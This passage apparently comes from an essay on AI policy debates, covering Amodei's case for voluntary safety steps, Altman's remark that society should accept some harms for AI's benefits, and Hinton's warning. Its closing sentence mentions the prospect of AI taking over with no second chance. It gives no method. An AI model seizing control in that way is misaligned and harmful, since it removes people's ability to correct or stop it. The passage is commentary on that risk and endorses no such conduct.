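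Amodei agreed with these critics that regulation would work better than promises, but he proposed voluntary steps because passing laws takes time. He and the critics disagreed about what companies should be free to do in the meantime. paddo complained that Amodei had largely accepted Coxon's warning and then published a plan to keep building.

In October, Altman said that OpenAI differs from some supporters of stricter safety measures because it thinks the world should accept that some bad things may happen, in return for the benefits of AI and the freedom to decide how to use it. Slovenske novice's *»Boter umetne inteligence« opozarja* reported the remark, which it took from another outlet. Altman's description works well for harms such as fraud, because people accept some fraud in return for convenient banking and can tighten the rules if it gets worse. But it works badly for the danger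 that most worries Hinton, who said that if AI takes over, "you don't get a second chance".
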